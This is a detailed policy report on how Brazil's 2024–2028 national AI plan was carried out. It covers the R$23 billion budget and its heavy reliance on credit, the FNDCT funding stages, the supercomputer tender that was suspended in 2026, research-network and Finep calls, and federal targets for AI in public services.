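# How Brazil's national AI plan (PBIA) was carried out in 2024 and 2025

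## The plan, its R$23 billion and the bodies that carry it out

The Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA) is the Brazilian federal government's artificial intelligence plan for 2024 to 2028. Subtitled "AI for the Good of All", it sets out R$23 billion (Brazilian reais) for computing, research, training, public services and industry. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) coordinates the plan, but little of the money comes from the ministry's ordinary budget. More than half is loans, and about a quarter is grants from a national science fund that has its own board and calendar.

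President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked for the plan in March 2024, at a meeting of the National Council for Science and Technology (CCT), which brings together ministers, scientists and business representatives. He wanted a feasible policy that Brazil could show to the world, according to Jornal da Chapada's *Lula lança Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial na 5ª Conferência Nacional* (2024). The drafting took four months. A week before the launch, the draft still had 62 actions, and Hugo Torres do Val, a planning ministry official, told the council that the actions, their aims and their budget details needed to be presented realistically, according to MCTI's *Ata da Reunião Ordinária do Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2024). The full council received the proposal on 29 July 2024, and Lula received it at the National Conference on Science, Technology and Innovation, which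 was due to open the next day.

### What the plan contains

The 31 immediate-impact actions are short projects for specific problems, such as automatic transcription of remote consultations in the public health system or a chatbot for Brazilian consulates. Many were already running. Two actions account for nearly half of the group's R$435 million, according to the project sheets in Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024). One is the state bank Caixa's internal project to speed up the settlement of old housing contracts, at R$40 million a year until 2026. The other is R$92.5 million in repayable funds for Take Blip, a chatbot company whose product was already in commercial use.

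The 54 structuring actions are the longer-term part of the plan and account for nearly all the money. They fall into five areas, which the government calls axes. Each action has a target, an estimated cost and a source of funds, and most have a deadline. A further 18 measures had no source of funds in July 2024, and the council left them out of both counts.

| Part of the plan | Actions | Planned (R$ billion) | Largest item (R$ billion) |
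|---|---|---|---|
| Axis 1: infrastructure and AI development | 13 | 5.79 | AI supercomputer, 1.8 |
| Axis 2: outreach and training | 8 | 1.15 | Technology residencies in companies, 0.25 |
| Axis 3: public services | 19 | 1.76, later 1.96 | Government-run "sovereign cloud", 1.0 |
| Axis 4: business innovation | 9 | 13.79 | AI for industrial-policy missions, 9.1 |
| Axis 5: regulation and governance | 5 | 0.10 | Centre for algorithmic transparency, 0.04 |
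| Immediate-impact actions | 31 | 0.44 | Caixa housing contracts, 0.12 |

Official documents disagree about the total because they use different amounts for public services, the third row of the table. With R$1.76 billion for that axis, the parts add up to R$23.03 billion, the figure given in July 2024 and in the final text, *AI for the Good of All* (2025), by MCTI and CGEE, a research centre that supported the drafting. In an August 2025 presentation, *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, Hugo Valadares, the MCTI director responsible for digital science and technology, used R$1.96 billion for the same axis and so arrived at R$23.23 billion. The next slide, which breaks the money down by source, still gives R$23.03 billion. Valadares gave no reason for the extra R$200 million, which is under 1% of the plan. It probably comes from a revision of the public-service axis, since an April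 2025 table on the government portal gov.br lists the grant money for 17 of the axis's 19 actions as "under review".

The breakdown by source matters more.

| Source | R$ billion | Share of 23.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit (FNDCT/Finep, BNDES and others) | 12.72 | 55% |
| FNDCT non-reimbursable funds | 5.57 | 24% |
| Ordinary federal budget | 2.90 | 13% |
| Private sector | 1.06 | 5% |
| State companies | 0.43 | 2% |
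| Other | 0.36 | 2% |

The FNDCT is the national science and technology fund, Finep is the federal innovation agency, and BNDES is the federal development bank. Credit here means loans, so even if the government makes the money available, the plan will reach its total only if companies find projects worth borrowing for.

Most of this credit is in Action 48, which sets aside R$9.1 billion for AI projects that serve the "missions" of Nova Indústria Brasil, the industrial policy that the government launched in 2024. That is about 40% of the whole plan, for a target of at least 500 projects by 2028. The Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia described the action as directing money from two programmes, Plano Mais Produção and Mais Inovação, towards AI. Both programmes already existed, so much of the R$9.1 billion looks like relabelled lending that might have happened anyway, though nobody has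 published an estimate of how much. The April 2025 table on gov.br lists no grant money for this action or for the R$2.3 billion data centre line. Together, the two come to R$11.4 billion, about nine-tenths of all the credit in the plan.

Grants and the ordinary budget, which do not have to be repaid, provide R$8.47 billion. The R$2.90 billion from the ordinary budget was a projection, according to a footnote, and still had to be confirmed in each year's budget. Congress votes on that budget and is not bound by a plan of this kind.

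### Who does what

MCTI coordinates the plan and chairs the board of the FNDCT, but it leaves most of the work to agencies. Finep gives grants to research institutions and companies, and also lends to companies. The research council, CNPq, pays for scholarships, individual research projects and the multi-year research networks called National Institutes of Science and Technology (INCTs). The National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) in Petrópolis runs the Santos Dumont supercomputer. The plan includes a promise to make it one of the world's top five supercomputers.

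A different body, the Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services (MGI), leads the public-service axis. It works through an "AI Core" whose other members are MCTI, the national school of public administration and two state-owned data companies, Serpro and Dataprev. BNDES lends alongside Finep. The ministries of health and education, Caixa and Embrapii, which co-finances industrial research, are responsible for other parts of the plan.

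Agencies with a role in the plan did not necessarily get bigger budgets of their own. The government's 2025 budget proposal, the first after the launch, cut the allocations of ten MCTI research units, including LNCC. LNCC was to receive R$10.378 million, according to an analysis by the pharmacology society SBFTE (2024). The FNDCT, a fund with different rules, was to pay for LNCC's new machines.

### How FNDCT money reaches a project

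The FNDCT dates from 1969 and has no staff or premises. Finep has served as its secretariat since 1971. The government split the fund's 2025 budget of R$14.67 billion evenly between grants and loans, according to the FNDCT's *Plano Anual de Investimento 2025*.

That even split is disputed. For three years the fund's board had asked for 60% in grants, and each year the economic ministries kept the share at half. In October 2025 Luis Fernandes, MCTI's executive secretary, explained to the board that loans do not count against the government's spending limit, so the economic ministries have an incentive to prefer them in a tight year. MCTI's *Ata da 3ª Reunião Ordinária do CD-FNDCT* (2025) records the exchange, in which one scientist on the board accused those ministries of systematically disregarding the board's decisions. The same incentive probably helps to explain why the R$23 billion plan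 relies so heavily on credit.

Congress first approves the annual budget law, which fixes how much the fund may spend. The board then approves an annual investment plan, which divides the grant money among investment programmes. Each programme has terms of reference, with annexes for particular initiatives. Based on these terms, Finep or CNPq opens a call for proposals, or invites or commissions a particular institution. After the selection, the agency commits the budget, signs the contract and pays the grant, usually in yearly instalments.

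Money that goes through CNPq requires one more step, a formal transfer from the fund to the council. For example, CNPq chose the AI research networks through a call dated 2024, and the transfer for them entered the federal accounting system on 8 September 2025, according to Transferegov's *TED 978693* (2025).

Because of these stages, the amounts approved, committed and paid for the same project can be quite different, which makes a reported sum easy to misread. An agency must commit the budget before it can sign a contract, and the paperwork in between delays payment. According to MCTI board minutes, late in 2024 the fund had committed its whole grant budget for the year but had paid out only R$4.53 billion of the R$6.11 billion it was allowed to pay. The economic ministries also cap payments, and in October 2025 Fernandes put the resulting backlog at around R$400 million. In December he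 reminded the board that the value of an approved project covers several years, while the annual accounts include only that year's portion (MCTI, *Ata da 4ª Reunião Ordinária do Conselho Diretor*, 2025).

### From announcement to set-up

In July 2024 the council proposed three layers of management for the PBIA: a high council, an executive committee and thematic chambers, with seats for business, universities and civil society. Two council members had already argued against creating another council because the CCT could do the job. The government dropped the proposal and had an existing body manage the plan, the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transformation (CIT Digital), whose members all come from the federal government.

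On 8 May 2025, more than nine months after the plan's launch, CIT Digital's executive committee adopted Resolution 2/2025, which created a working group to manage the plan. The resolution took effect on 12 May, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Resolution establishing Working Group for management of Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025). MCTI coordinates the group, whose 15 members are ministries, funding agencies and similar public bodies. Valadares listed the group's duties as monitoring the plan, proposing changes to it, working to a yearly programme, and reporting on progress once a year to the executive committee and the CCT. The working group has none of the outside seats included in the 2024 proposal.

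The final text followed soon after. IIA-LNCC's *Final Version* (2025), a notice dated 16 June from LNCC's artificial intelligence institute, described the text as recently published. The final text kept the total and the five axes of July 2024.

The FNDCT's ten investment programmes dated from 2023, before the PBIA, and did not properly cover some of the new actions. A review began in October 2024, and by 14 May 2025 FNDCT minutes included a Programme 11, "IA Brasil", for the plan's actions. The annual investment plan allocated it R$5 billion for 2025 to 2029, out of R$48 billion for all twelve programmes. The R$5 billion nearly matches the grants listed under Programme 11 in the April table on gov.br, which total R$4.99 billion including the supercomputer. Other actions, including the grants for AI equipment in research institutions, stayed in older programmes.

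The allocation for 2025 was R$500 million, of which the fund had executed R$288.1 million by its December board meeting. Little more was available because earlier projects had already claimed most of the year's R$7.33 billion in grants, leaving R$909 million according to the FNDCT plan.

The calendar for 2025 also slipped. The year's budget did not become law until 10 April, so the annual investment plan reached the board only in the second quarter. Several parts of the PBIA were waiting for it. In his August presentation Valadares named these as launches that would follow approval of the annual plan, in the second half of 2025:

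- high-speed networks to link the supercomputing centres
- grants for sustainable energy in data centres and AI facilities
- a national stack of AI software
- large AI models in Portuguese
- joint research with South America and Africa
- two expert networks, one on AI governance in Brazil and one on the country's part in international debates

These items were estimated at about R$2.1 billion in July 2024. Four of them, the software stack, the Portuguese model and the two networks, had twelve-month targets. If the twelve months ran from the launch, all four began after their deadlines had passed.

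The approval seems to have come earlier than Valadares's wording implies. FNDCT minutes from the spring date the board's decision to 28 May 2025, and in October Fernandes said the board had approved the annual plan in May. He was speaking about the loan half of the plan, so the date is a little less certain for the grants, but both halves were part of the same round of decisions. Valadares, an MCTI director, still described the approval as pending in late August, perhaps because he was using old slides. His table on public services reports the position in May, under a heading that says 2024 and almost certainly means 2025. He may also have used "approval" to mean the steps after the board's vote, since the annual plan left the details of IA Brasil to terms of reference, which Finep and CNPq needed before they could open a call.

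## The AI supercomputer: one upgrade and an unfinished purchase

The government promised that the plan's R$1.8 billion AI supercomputer would be among the five most powerful in the world. By the end of 2025 Brazil had a much faster research computer in Petrópolis, but the oil company Petrobras had paid for it under a deal older than the plan. The planned supercomputer was still with a technical committee. Its tender opened in August 2026 and stopped in October, before any company had bid.

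### The Santos Dumont upgrade

The Santos Dumont supercomputer began operating in 2015 at 1.1 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). An oil consortium led by Petrobras supported an expansion to 5.1 petaflops in 2019 (Pesquisa FAPESP, 2024). The magazine reported in March 2024 that Petrobras would pay about R$100 million for the next expansion, which LNCC then expected to finish installing by July or August.

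LNCC's *Expansão do Supercomputador Santos Dumont* reports that the laboratory and Eviden, the supercomputing arm of the French group Atos, signed the US$19.4 million deal on 27 March 2024, four months before the government launched the plan. The notice calls the document both a contract and a memorandum of understanding, so the binding contract may have been signed slightly later. Data Center Dynamics' *Brazil's National Scientific Computing Lab begins upgrade of Santos Dumont supercomputer* dates the announcement to April 2024, also well before the launch.

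Petrobras also paid for the new cooling system. FACC's *Contrato de Compra e Venda de Equipamentos* (2024) sets the price at R$5.5 million and lists a cooperation agreement with the oil company as the source of the money. FACC, the private foundation that handles purchases for LNCC, is also the buyer of the new machine.

The PBIA neither started nor paid for the upgrade, but Atos's *Santos Dumont, LNCC supercomputer, receives fourfold upgrade* (2025) presents it as part of the government's first investment step towards the plan. LNCC's *Relatório Anual* for 2025 also places it in the plan's first stage, and official counts of progress include it, which overstates the plan's role.

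The upgraded Santos Dumont now serves more than 2,500 users in over 400 research projects. LNCC reports that water use for cooling fell from about 8,000 litres a month to about 500 litres a year. The machine ranked 107th in the June 2025 TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

Santos Dumont's speed depends on what is counted. TOP500 lists the new part with a theoretical peak of 20.3 petaflops and a measured speed of 14.3. LNCC adds 4 petaflops from the older part for a total of 24, while the government's news agency has used 27 without a breakdown. The ranking dates the new part to 2024 and LNCC's report dates it to 2025, perhaps because it was installed in one year and opened to users in the next. These differences don't affect the comparison with the promise, since fifth place in June 2026 required 1,000 petaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), about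 70 times the measured speed of Santos Dumont.

### From a committee to a suspended tender

LNCC set up a commission for the new purchase on 25 September 2025, almost fourteen months after the plan's launch. The order, Portaria 605 (LNCC, 2025), appointed six people from the laboratory and two outside computer scientists, one from the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul and one from the University of Campinas. The commission was to write the technical criteria, ask suppliers for information, draft the request for proposals and assess the bids. At the end of the year it was still working on the requirements.

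In August 2026 the government changed its plan and decided to buy two supercomputers, one American and one Chinese, for more than R$2 billion, according to Meio News' *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026). FACC and LNCC signed the terms of reference for the first machine on 19 August. The next day Lula announced its site, a science park in Macaíba, near Natal in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte. LNCC will still run the project.

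The money comes from the FNDCT, through a R$960 million agreement with Finep that runs until August 2030. That amount is a little over half of the R$1.8 billion in the plan. The tender, Public Selection 27/2026, gives an estimated price of R$959 million.

Bids were due on 8 October. Queiroz (2026) reported in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, for the news site Capital Digital, that FACC first postponed the deadline to 4 November. By then a correction to the tender documents had changed the scoring and the performance tests. The new deadline fell after the presidential run-off of 25 October, but Sandoval (2026) reported in *Lula da Silva gana las elecciones presidenciales en Brasil* that Lula was re-elected, so there would be no change of government.

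On 29 October FACC also cancelled the November session and ordered a consolidated version of the technical specifications. Once it republishes the documents, companies will again have 35 working days to prepare. FACC had still not set a new date by 3 November, according to Queiroz (2026) in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*. Even if it had republished the documents the next day, the 35 working days would have run until about Christmas, so a choice of supplier before 2027 was already very unlikely.

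### What the tender asks for

Under FACC's *Termo de Referência* for the purchase, one company must supply the processors, at least 50 petabytes of storage, the network and the software, then install everything and support it for five years. The equipment must use no more than 3 megawatts (MW) of electricity in total.

Most of the technical score comes from MLPerf, a set of standard tests in which a computer trains or runs a known AI model under fixed rules. The training tests measure how long a machine takes to bring a model to a set quality, and the tests of a finished model measure how many tokens (fragments of words) the machine produces per second. Bidders must also measure the electricity used. The original weights were as follows.

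| Technical criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Time to train a language model from scratch | 20% |
| Time to fine-tune an existing model | 15% |
| Output when processing requests in bulk | 15% |
| Output when answering users within time limits | 10% |
| Output per unit of energy | 10% |
| Storage performance | 10% |
| Hours of mentoring by the supplier's researchers | 5% |
| Time to deliver and commission the machine | 15% |

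The best bidder on each criterion gets full marks, and the others get marks in proportion to the best result. A machine that takes twice as long as the fastest one to train the test model gets half marks. The terms set no minimum result for the MLPerf tests, so a sole bidder would get full marks on all of them, however slow its machine.

The document also gives two conflicting scoring formulas. The table above bases the score mainly on speed, with 10% for energy efficiency. An earlier chapter bases half the score on training models and half on running them, and measures both by results per unit of energy. A supplier would probably design a different machine for each formula.

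The larger change was to the final mark, which originally gave 70% to the technical score and 30% to price. The correction kept the 70%, gave 20% to national production and left 10% for price. A bid 25% more expensive than the cheapest earns 80 of the 100 points for price, so it would have lost 6 points in the final mark under the old weights and loses 2 under the new ones. National production can add up to 20 points, and companies prove it by showing that they meet the Processo Produtivo Básico (PPB), a set of manufacturing steps they must carry out in Brazil. However, Queiroz found no clear rule for turning that proof into a score, and the old formulas with 30% for price remained in the main tender document.

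FACC is to pay three equal instalments of about R$319.7 million, the first on signing the contract, the second after final acceptance of the machine and the third twelve months after acceptance. The supplier has up to 520 days from the contract to deliver. If the parties signed on 1 March 2027, for example, delivery could take until 2 August 2028. Installation and testing would follow, then thirty days of supervised operation before final acceptance. On that timetable, researchers would get the machine in the last months of the plan, which ends in 2028. The last payment would fall due in the second half of 2029 at the earliest, when the Finep agreement would have less than a year left.

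The original scoring gives suppliers a reason to be quicker. A bid that needs more than 360 days for delivery and commissioning gets no points for speed, which can lower its final score by more than 10 points. In the same example, the machine would be ready in late February 2028 if the work took 360 days. The correction made this rule unclear too, and Queiroz wanted to know how FACC would treat bids between 361 and 520 days.

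### Petaflops, precision and the "top 10"

The new machine should reach 7,200 petaflops, against 27 for Santos Dumont, according to Vilela (2026), in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a report for the state agency Agência Brasil. That would make it about 270 times as fast, but the two figures almost certainly measure different things. In the same report, the science minister, Luciana Santos, says the new machine will be one of the ten most powerful in the world.

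The more bits a computer uses to store a number, the more precise that number can be. A 64-bit number has about sixteen significant digits, which simulations of the climate or an oil reservoir often need because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. A 16-bit number has about three, which is enough for much of the work of training a neural network. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, but some trained AI models still run acceptably at that precision. Less precise calculations need less circuitry and energy, so the same chip can do many more of them per second.

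The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed in 64-bit calculations, and the figures for Santos Dumont are also 64-bit. The Macaíba tender requires 16-bit calculation and lists 64-bit and 4-bit as desirable extras. Agência Brasil did not give the precision behind the 7,200 petaflops. If it were 64-bit, the machine would be more than three times as fast as the leader of the June 2026 list, LineShine in Shenzhen, which TOP500 (2026) put at 2,198 petaflops. The figure is probably for a lower precision, since the minister spoke only of the "top 10".

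The power limit supports the same conclusion. The American machines in second, third and fourth place in June 2026 were El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists their power draw as 29.7, 24.6 and 38.7 MW, which is eight to thirteen times the 3 MW Macaíba will have. Smaller machines can be more efficient. Kairos in Toulouse, among the most efficient in late 2025, performs about 73 billion calculations per second for each watt, according to StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025). At that rate, 3 MW would give about 220 petaflops, and reaching 7,200 would take 33 times the efficiency of Kairos.

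The minister's claim looks very doubtful on the TOP500. Japan's Fugaku ranked ninth in June 2026 with 442 petaflops, twice what 3 MW would allow at the efficiency of Kairos. Chips will improve by 2028, but so will competing machines, and chips designed for AI are often somewhat slower at 64-bit arithmetic. The original promise of fifth place is even further out of reach, since matching the fifth machine on the June list would have required more than four times the efficiency of Kairos.

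The claim is more plausible on a separate ranking, HPL-MxP, which allows less precise calculation. SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan ranked fifth there in November 2025 with 3,300 petaflops, so a Brazilian machine that achieved 7,200 would have ranked at least fifth. But 7,200 is a theoretical maximum, and the measured speed would be lower. Entry to these rankings is also voluntary, and many large, privately owned AI clusters are missing from them, so a machine in the top ten of the list may not be among the ten fastest in the world.

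It is also unclear what would oblige a supplier to reach 7,200 petaflops, because the original terms of reference contain no target in petaflops. The machine's speed would depend on competition between bidders, the price ceiling and the power limit.

### The second machine

The Chinese half of the August announcement is a separate project in Rio de Janeiro. The national research and education network, RNP, is to carry it out with two Chinese companies, Huawei, which makes AI chips and network equipment, and iFlytek, which specialises in speech and language software. Vilela puts the public investment at R$1.276 billion over five years and says operations are planned to start in July 2027. Besides computing capacity, the project includes a Brazilian large language model, other models in Portuguese and a national AI software stack.

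If both timetables held, this machine would start before the one in Macaíba, perhaps by a year or more. Its budget is also larger, but it covers research and training as well as equipment, so the two sums are not directly comparable. Together they come to about R$2.24 billion, more than the R$1.8 billion the plan had set aside for one supercomputer. Sources differ on the total for the whole August package. Queiroz gives R$2.3 billion, while Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) gives R$2.5 billion, including chip development.

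### Sovereignty and the criticism of the tender

The government's main argument for buying is that Brazil depends too much on computers abroad. Luciana Santos said that 60% of Brazilian processing is done outside the country, but she did not say how this was measured. In the terms of reference, LNCC and FACC add that foreign capacity is expensive and not always available at the scale needed to train large models. The choice of site is meant to reduce the technological gap between regions, and the Northeast has plenty of renewable energy. Rio Grande do Norte is Brazil's leading producer of wind power.

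Several clauses in the FACC document partly support the sovereignty argument. The supplier may not send data out of the system or change its software remotely without permission. Models trained on the machine must also run on other companies' hardware, and bidders who cannot ensure this are disqualified. The supplier must also provide extensive training, including courses for at least 1,000 Brazilian specialists in three years. The minister spoke of 5,000 people in five years, but that figure is not in the original terms.

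Before the supercomputer arrives, the supplier must lend LNCC at least 5% of the promised capacity so that work on language models can begin. The correction extended the deadline for this from 90 to 180 days and allowed remote access, including through a cloud service. Queiroz points out that the documents do not clearly require the computers providing this interim capacity to be in Brazil. A project meant to end dependence on foreign processing could therefore rely on it at the start.

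Other criticisms concern the tender itself. It does not allow consortia, which leaves one company responsible for everything but could exclude firms that would need partners to cover hardware, support and research. Fewer bidders would make the lack of minimum test results more serious. FACC pays a third of the money before delivery, although the supplier must first provide a guarantee for the full advance. The general performance guarantee is 10% of the contract in one document and 5% in another, a difference of about R$48 million. The draft contract also has blanks where it should identify the agreements for using the site in Macaíba.

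Most of these are drafting errors that a consolidated text could correct. The suspension may have been the better choice, since a losing bidder could have used the contradictions to challenge the result.

Rewording the terms will not change where the technology comes from. The terms accept any maker's processors, but many of the software products they list as examples, such as CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, belong to the American company Nvidia. That may be why the press called the machine American before anyone had bid. The new points for national production reward manufacturing in Brazil, but a company can earn them with imported AI chips. The government is also backing work on chips based on RISC-V, an open design standard that any country can use, but it expects this work to take 10 to 15 years.

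## Research calls and AI projects in public services

CNPq and Finep were already funding AI research and AI tools in government while a committee was still handling the supercomputer purchase. By late 2025, CNPq had chosen at least seven AI research networks, above the target of four, and Finep was supporting 25 projects for federal bodies. But MCTI also counts grants from calls open to every field, and projects from calls that Finep opened in 2022 and 2023. Several launches that MCTI had promised for the second half of 2025 happened only in 2026, and others were only partly carried out.

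### The AI research networks

The AI networks came out of a general INCT call that was open to any theme but listed AI first among its priorities, according to CNPq (2024). MCTI had issued the programme's rules on 10 October 2024, about ten weeks after the plan's launch.

Valadares listed seven AI networks in August 2025: three in Pernambuco and one each in Pará, Minas Gerais, São Paulo and Rio Grande do Sul. Four are in the North or Northeast. None is in the Centre-West, although the plan promised centres of excellence to support research in every region.

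The FNDCT is transferring R$93 million to CNPq for these networks between 22 August 2025 and 21 August 2030, according to FNDCT's *Cadastro de Plano de Ação* (2025). That averages R$13.3 million per network, or about R$2.7 million a year. The funding continues for about 20 months after the plan ends. The São Paulo network, a University of São Paulo institute that works on AI for social good, gets R$14.99 million, according to CNPq's *Resultado Final Chamada INCT 46/2024* (2025).

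In October 2025 Luis Fernandes, then acting minister, gave a Senate committee higher figures of nine AI networks, up from three before the call, and R$98 million (Senado Federal, *27ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática*, 2025). The extra R$5 million looks too small for two more networks, since other winners on the same page of CNPq's list got between R$9 million and R$15 million each. The health ministry and the state research foundations also took part in the call and may be paying for part of the two. Fernandes may also have counted networks that mainly apply AI to another field.

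CNPq beat the target on either count. Its funding for these networks is also more likely to be a result of the plan than any other research spending, because CNPq chose them after the launch, from a call that favoured AI, and the money comes from the new IA Brasil programme. Some of them might have won funding without the plan, since the INCT programme has existed since 2008 and the University of São Paulo's proposal scored 9.95, presumably out of 10.

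### Counting AI grants in general calls

CNPq also supported 808 AI-focused proposals worth about R$125 million, according to Valadares. They come from two of its regular calls.

| CNPq call | AI-focused proposals | Share of all proposals | Value (R$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 512 | 12% | 102 |
| Productivity grants | 296 | 5% | 22 |
| Total | 808 | 8% | 125 |

Universal supports projects in any field of knowledge, a rule that CNPq (2026) repeats in the latest edition, and productivity grants are stipends for established researchers. Neither is an AI call. Officials classed the 808 proposals as AI after they had won in open competition.

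Crediting the R$125 million to the plan requires knowing how much AI research CNPq would have funded without it. Valadares did not give the share of AI in the Universal call before July 2024, which would be the obvious comparison. If that share was already 11% or 12%, the plan made almost no difference here. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the plan, since interest in AI grew in most sciences during those years. Valadares also did not define "AI-focused", and a loose definition could include a soil science project that uses an off-the-shelf image classifier.

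The plan sets aside R$873 million for AI research and development. If MCTI counts the R$125 million in full, it can report about a seventh of that programme as done without having opened any new calls.

### Finep's thematic centres

Finep supports four AI "thematic centres" with R$52 million, or R$13 million each, for research infrastructure that several groups can share. Fernandes reported the same total in October, but neither he nor Valadares said when the awards were made, so some may be older than the plan.

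Valadares put the initial demand in the next call at R$447 million for 447 AI projects. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, probably because somebody typed the same number twice. In a presentation on 24 April, Finep (2025) gave a minimum of R$5 million per proposal for thematic centres, so R$447 million could cover 89 proposals at most, and 447 proposals would need more than R$2.2 billion. The call had R$500 million for five themes, of which digital transformation was the closest to AI, so even demand of R$447 million would have taken up most of the budget.

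Another call also offers R$500 million, for applied research at thematic centres across six themes, according to Finep's *Pesquisa Aplicada em Centros Temáticos 2025* (2025). AI is not one of the themes. The closest is digital transformation, which gets R$80 million. Although the call has 2025 in its title, the University of Brasília planned to submit its proposal on 22 May 2026.

### The launches promised for late 2025

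The launches waiting for the FNDCT investment plan needed the board's vote. A coordinating committee then had to approve annexes with the working details of each IA Brasil initiative, according to MCTI's *Programa Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*. The research networks had their annex by August, but other initiatives took longer.

| Promised launch | What followed |
|---|---|
| CNPq call for AI only | A call for small companies and startups opened in August 2026 |
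| AI scholarships in Brazil and abroad | MCTI reported some in October 2025, without numbers |
| Large AI models in Portuguese | Part of the August 2026 package |
| National AI software stack | Part of the August 2026 package |
| High-speed networks for supercomputing | MCTI reported a network in October 2025, under an older programme |
| Research with South America and Africa | Partial match: a 2026 BRICS call that includes AI |
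| Expert networks on AI governance | MCTI was waiting for Congress in October 2025 |

The CNPq call opened on 19 August 2026 with R$50 million for scholarships, according to CNPq (2026). It pays for researchers to work on AI in small companies and startups, at up to R$300,000 per project, so the money would cover at least 166 projects. Each company must add at least 20% of the amount it requests. Applications closed on 9 October, and CNPq scheduled the final result for December 2026. The file number dates from 2025, so staff had begun the paperwork by then. This may not be the call Valadares announced, because his was under research and development and this one belongs to the plan's business axis.

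There is little information on scholarships. Fernandes told the Senate that CNPq and Capes, the education ministry's agency for postgraduate study, had AI scholarships under way, including doctorates abroad. At the same hearing, Fernando Filgueiras, a director at the education ministry, said the expansion at Capes was still in progress. He also said the ministry had authorised 8,104 undergraduate places in AI and related degrees in 2024 alone, compared with the 5,000 the plan asked for. This total includes places at private universities, and many of the courses must have applied before the plan came out.

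The government made the Portuguese models and the software stack part of the Rio de Janeiro project that it announced in August 2026, about a year after Valadares had promised them. By then some companies were already working on narrower models with Finep grants. Finep had R$170 million for a call on digital technologies that included generative AI, and applicants requested a total of R$3.2 billion for 450 projects. By April 2025 it had approved ten, worth R$93 million. The largest, at about R$30 million, is for speech recognition and language models that can follow a conversation between doctor and patient in Brazilian Portuguese. Another company is training a model on Brazilian law, and a third is building one for engineers that processes both text and images. These products would be useful if they work, but each serves one profession, and the plan promised general models of world standard.

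The remaining items are harder to track. Fernandes said that the research network RNP had set up a high-performance network for AI, with money from a programme that predates IA Brasil. He also said that MCTI was waiting for the Chamber of Deputies to pass the AI bill before expanding its governance work, which probably explains why the two expert networks were late. The BRICS call (CNPq, 2026) lists large language models among its themes, but the BRICS group includes only a few African countries and no South American country besides Brazil. Fernandes did not mention the grants for sustainable energy in data centres, though he was skipping items to save time.

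### How Finep buys AI for government

In Finep's calls for "AI solutions for government", a federal body describes a problem it wants AI to solve, and companies compete for a grant to develop the solution. The winner first builds a proof of concept, a small version that shows whether the idea works. The federal body has to approve it before the company can continue. If the idea fails, Finep loses only the first part of the grant.

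| Round | Challenges | Projects | Approved proofs of concept | Granted (R$ million) | Paid (R$ million) | Projects end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 22.1 | 19.0 | 2025 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 31.4 | 19.2 | 2026 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | none yet | 21.2 | 2.3 | 2026 and 2027 |
| Total | 31 | 25 | 16 | 74.7 | 40.5 | |

Valadares presented these figures in August 2025, but they were at least four months old, since Finep had shown the same ones on 24 April. Finep had paid 86% of the first round's money, where every proof of concept had passed, and 11% of the third's, where none had passed yet, which fits the design. There are six more challenges than projects, so some public bodies probably found no suitable company.

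The first two rounds predate the PBIA. The first appears in Finep's *Soluções de IA para o Poder Público* (2022), which dates from the previous government, and the second in Finep's *Soluções de IA para o Poder Público* (2023). Companies had until 28 September 2023 to apply for the second, according to the software industry association ABES (2023). The third most likely opened in 2024, since seven of its eight companies had contracts by April 2025, but it could have opened before or after the PBIA's launch that July.

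Rounds one and two, which opened before the plan existed, account for R$38.2 million of the R$40.5 million paid to companies, or about 94%. Caetano Penna, a director of CGEE, which helped draft the PBIA, told the Senate that these calls resulted from the 2021 national AI strategy, but MCTI presents them as deliveries of the new plan.

The health insurance regulator, ANS, took part in the first round, and Finep gave R$2.8 million for a system to automate private insurers' reimbursements to the public health service. The PBIA listed this project from the start, with the same sum, among its 31 immediate-impact actions.

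Some of the tools may well be valuable. Finep says one of them, for the health surveillance agency's licensing of companies, can cut the time for analysing an application by up to 75%, but it did not say how much time the agency has saved in practice.

### PrioScan

PrioScan illustrates what these calls can produce and how little the agencies have published about results. The Hospital de Clínicas de Porto Alegre, a large public hospital in the south, wanted a system to identify which chest X-rays its doctors should look at first. Without one, a patient with a collapsed lung may wait behind several people whose images are normal.

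The software calculates a severity index from the image and the patient's medical history. The hospital can use the index to decide the order in which doctors write their reports and see patients. Because doctors still make the diagnosis, setting this order is easier to automate safely than diagnosis itself. However, if the software gives a serious case a low score, that patient may wait longer than under a simple queue.

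Valadares put Finep's support at R$3.5 million, while Finep's own figure in April was R$3.2 million. The hospital was in the second round, and the grant's reference number, 0097/24, suggests that Finep handled it early in 2024, before the plan's launch. Eight of the nine companies in that round had passed the proof of concept by April 2025. PrioScan's company was probably one of them, but neither source names the company that had not passed.

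Neither Finep nor MCTI has reported any results for PrioScan. An approved proof of concept shows only that the hospital thought the work should continue. The most useful results would be the waiting time for urgent cases before and after its introduction, and the number of serious cases it ranked too low. Projects in this round have until 2026 to finish, so the lack of a final evaluation in 2025 is understandable.

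### MGI's targets for the end of 2026

The management ministry (MGI) has its own targets for AI in the federal administration. Valadares's misdated table almost certainly shows the situation in May 2025, because it lists the 2024 statistics as complete.

| Target for the end of 2026 | Position in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Identify and structure 25 AI projects | 18 identified, 6 structured |
| Create 25 AI solutions | 6 under way |
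| Launch one AI platform for the public sector | Still being defined |
| Train 115,000 civil servants | 12,000 trained |
| Publish statistics on AI adoption every year | Done for 2024 |

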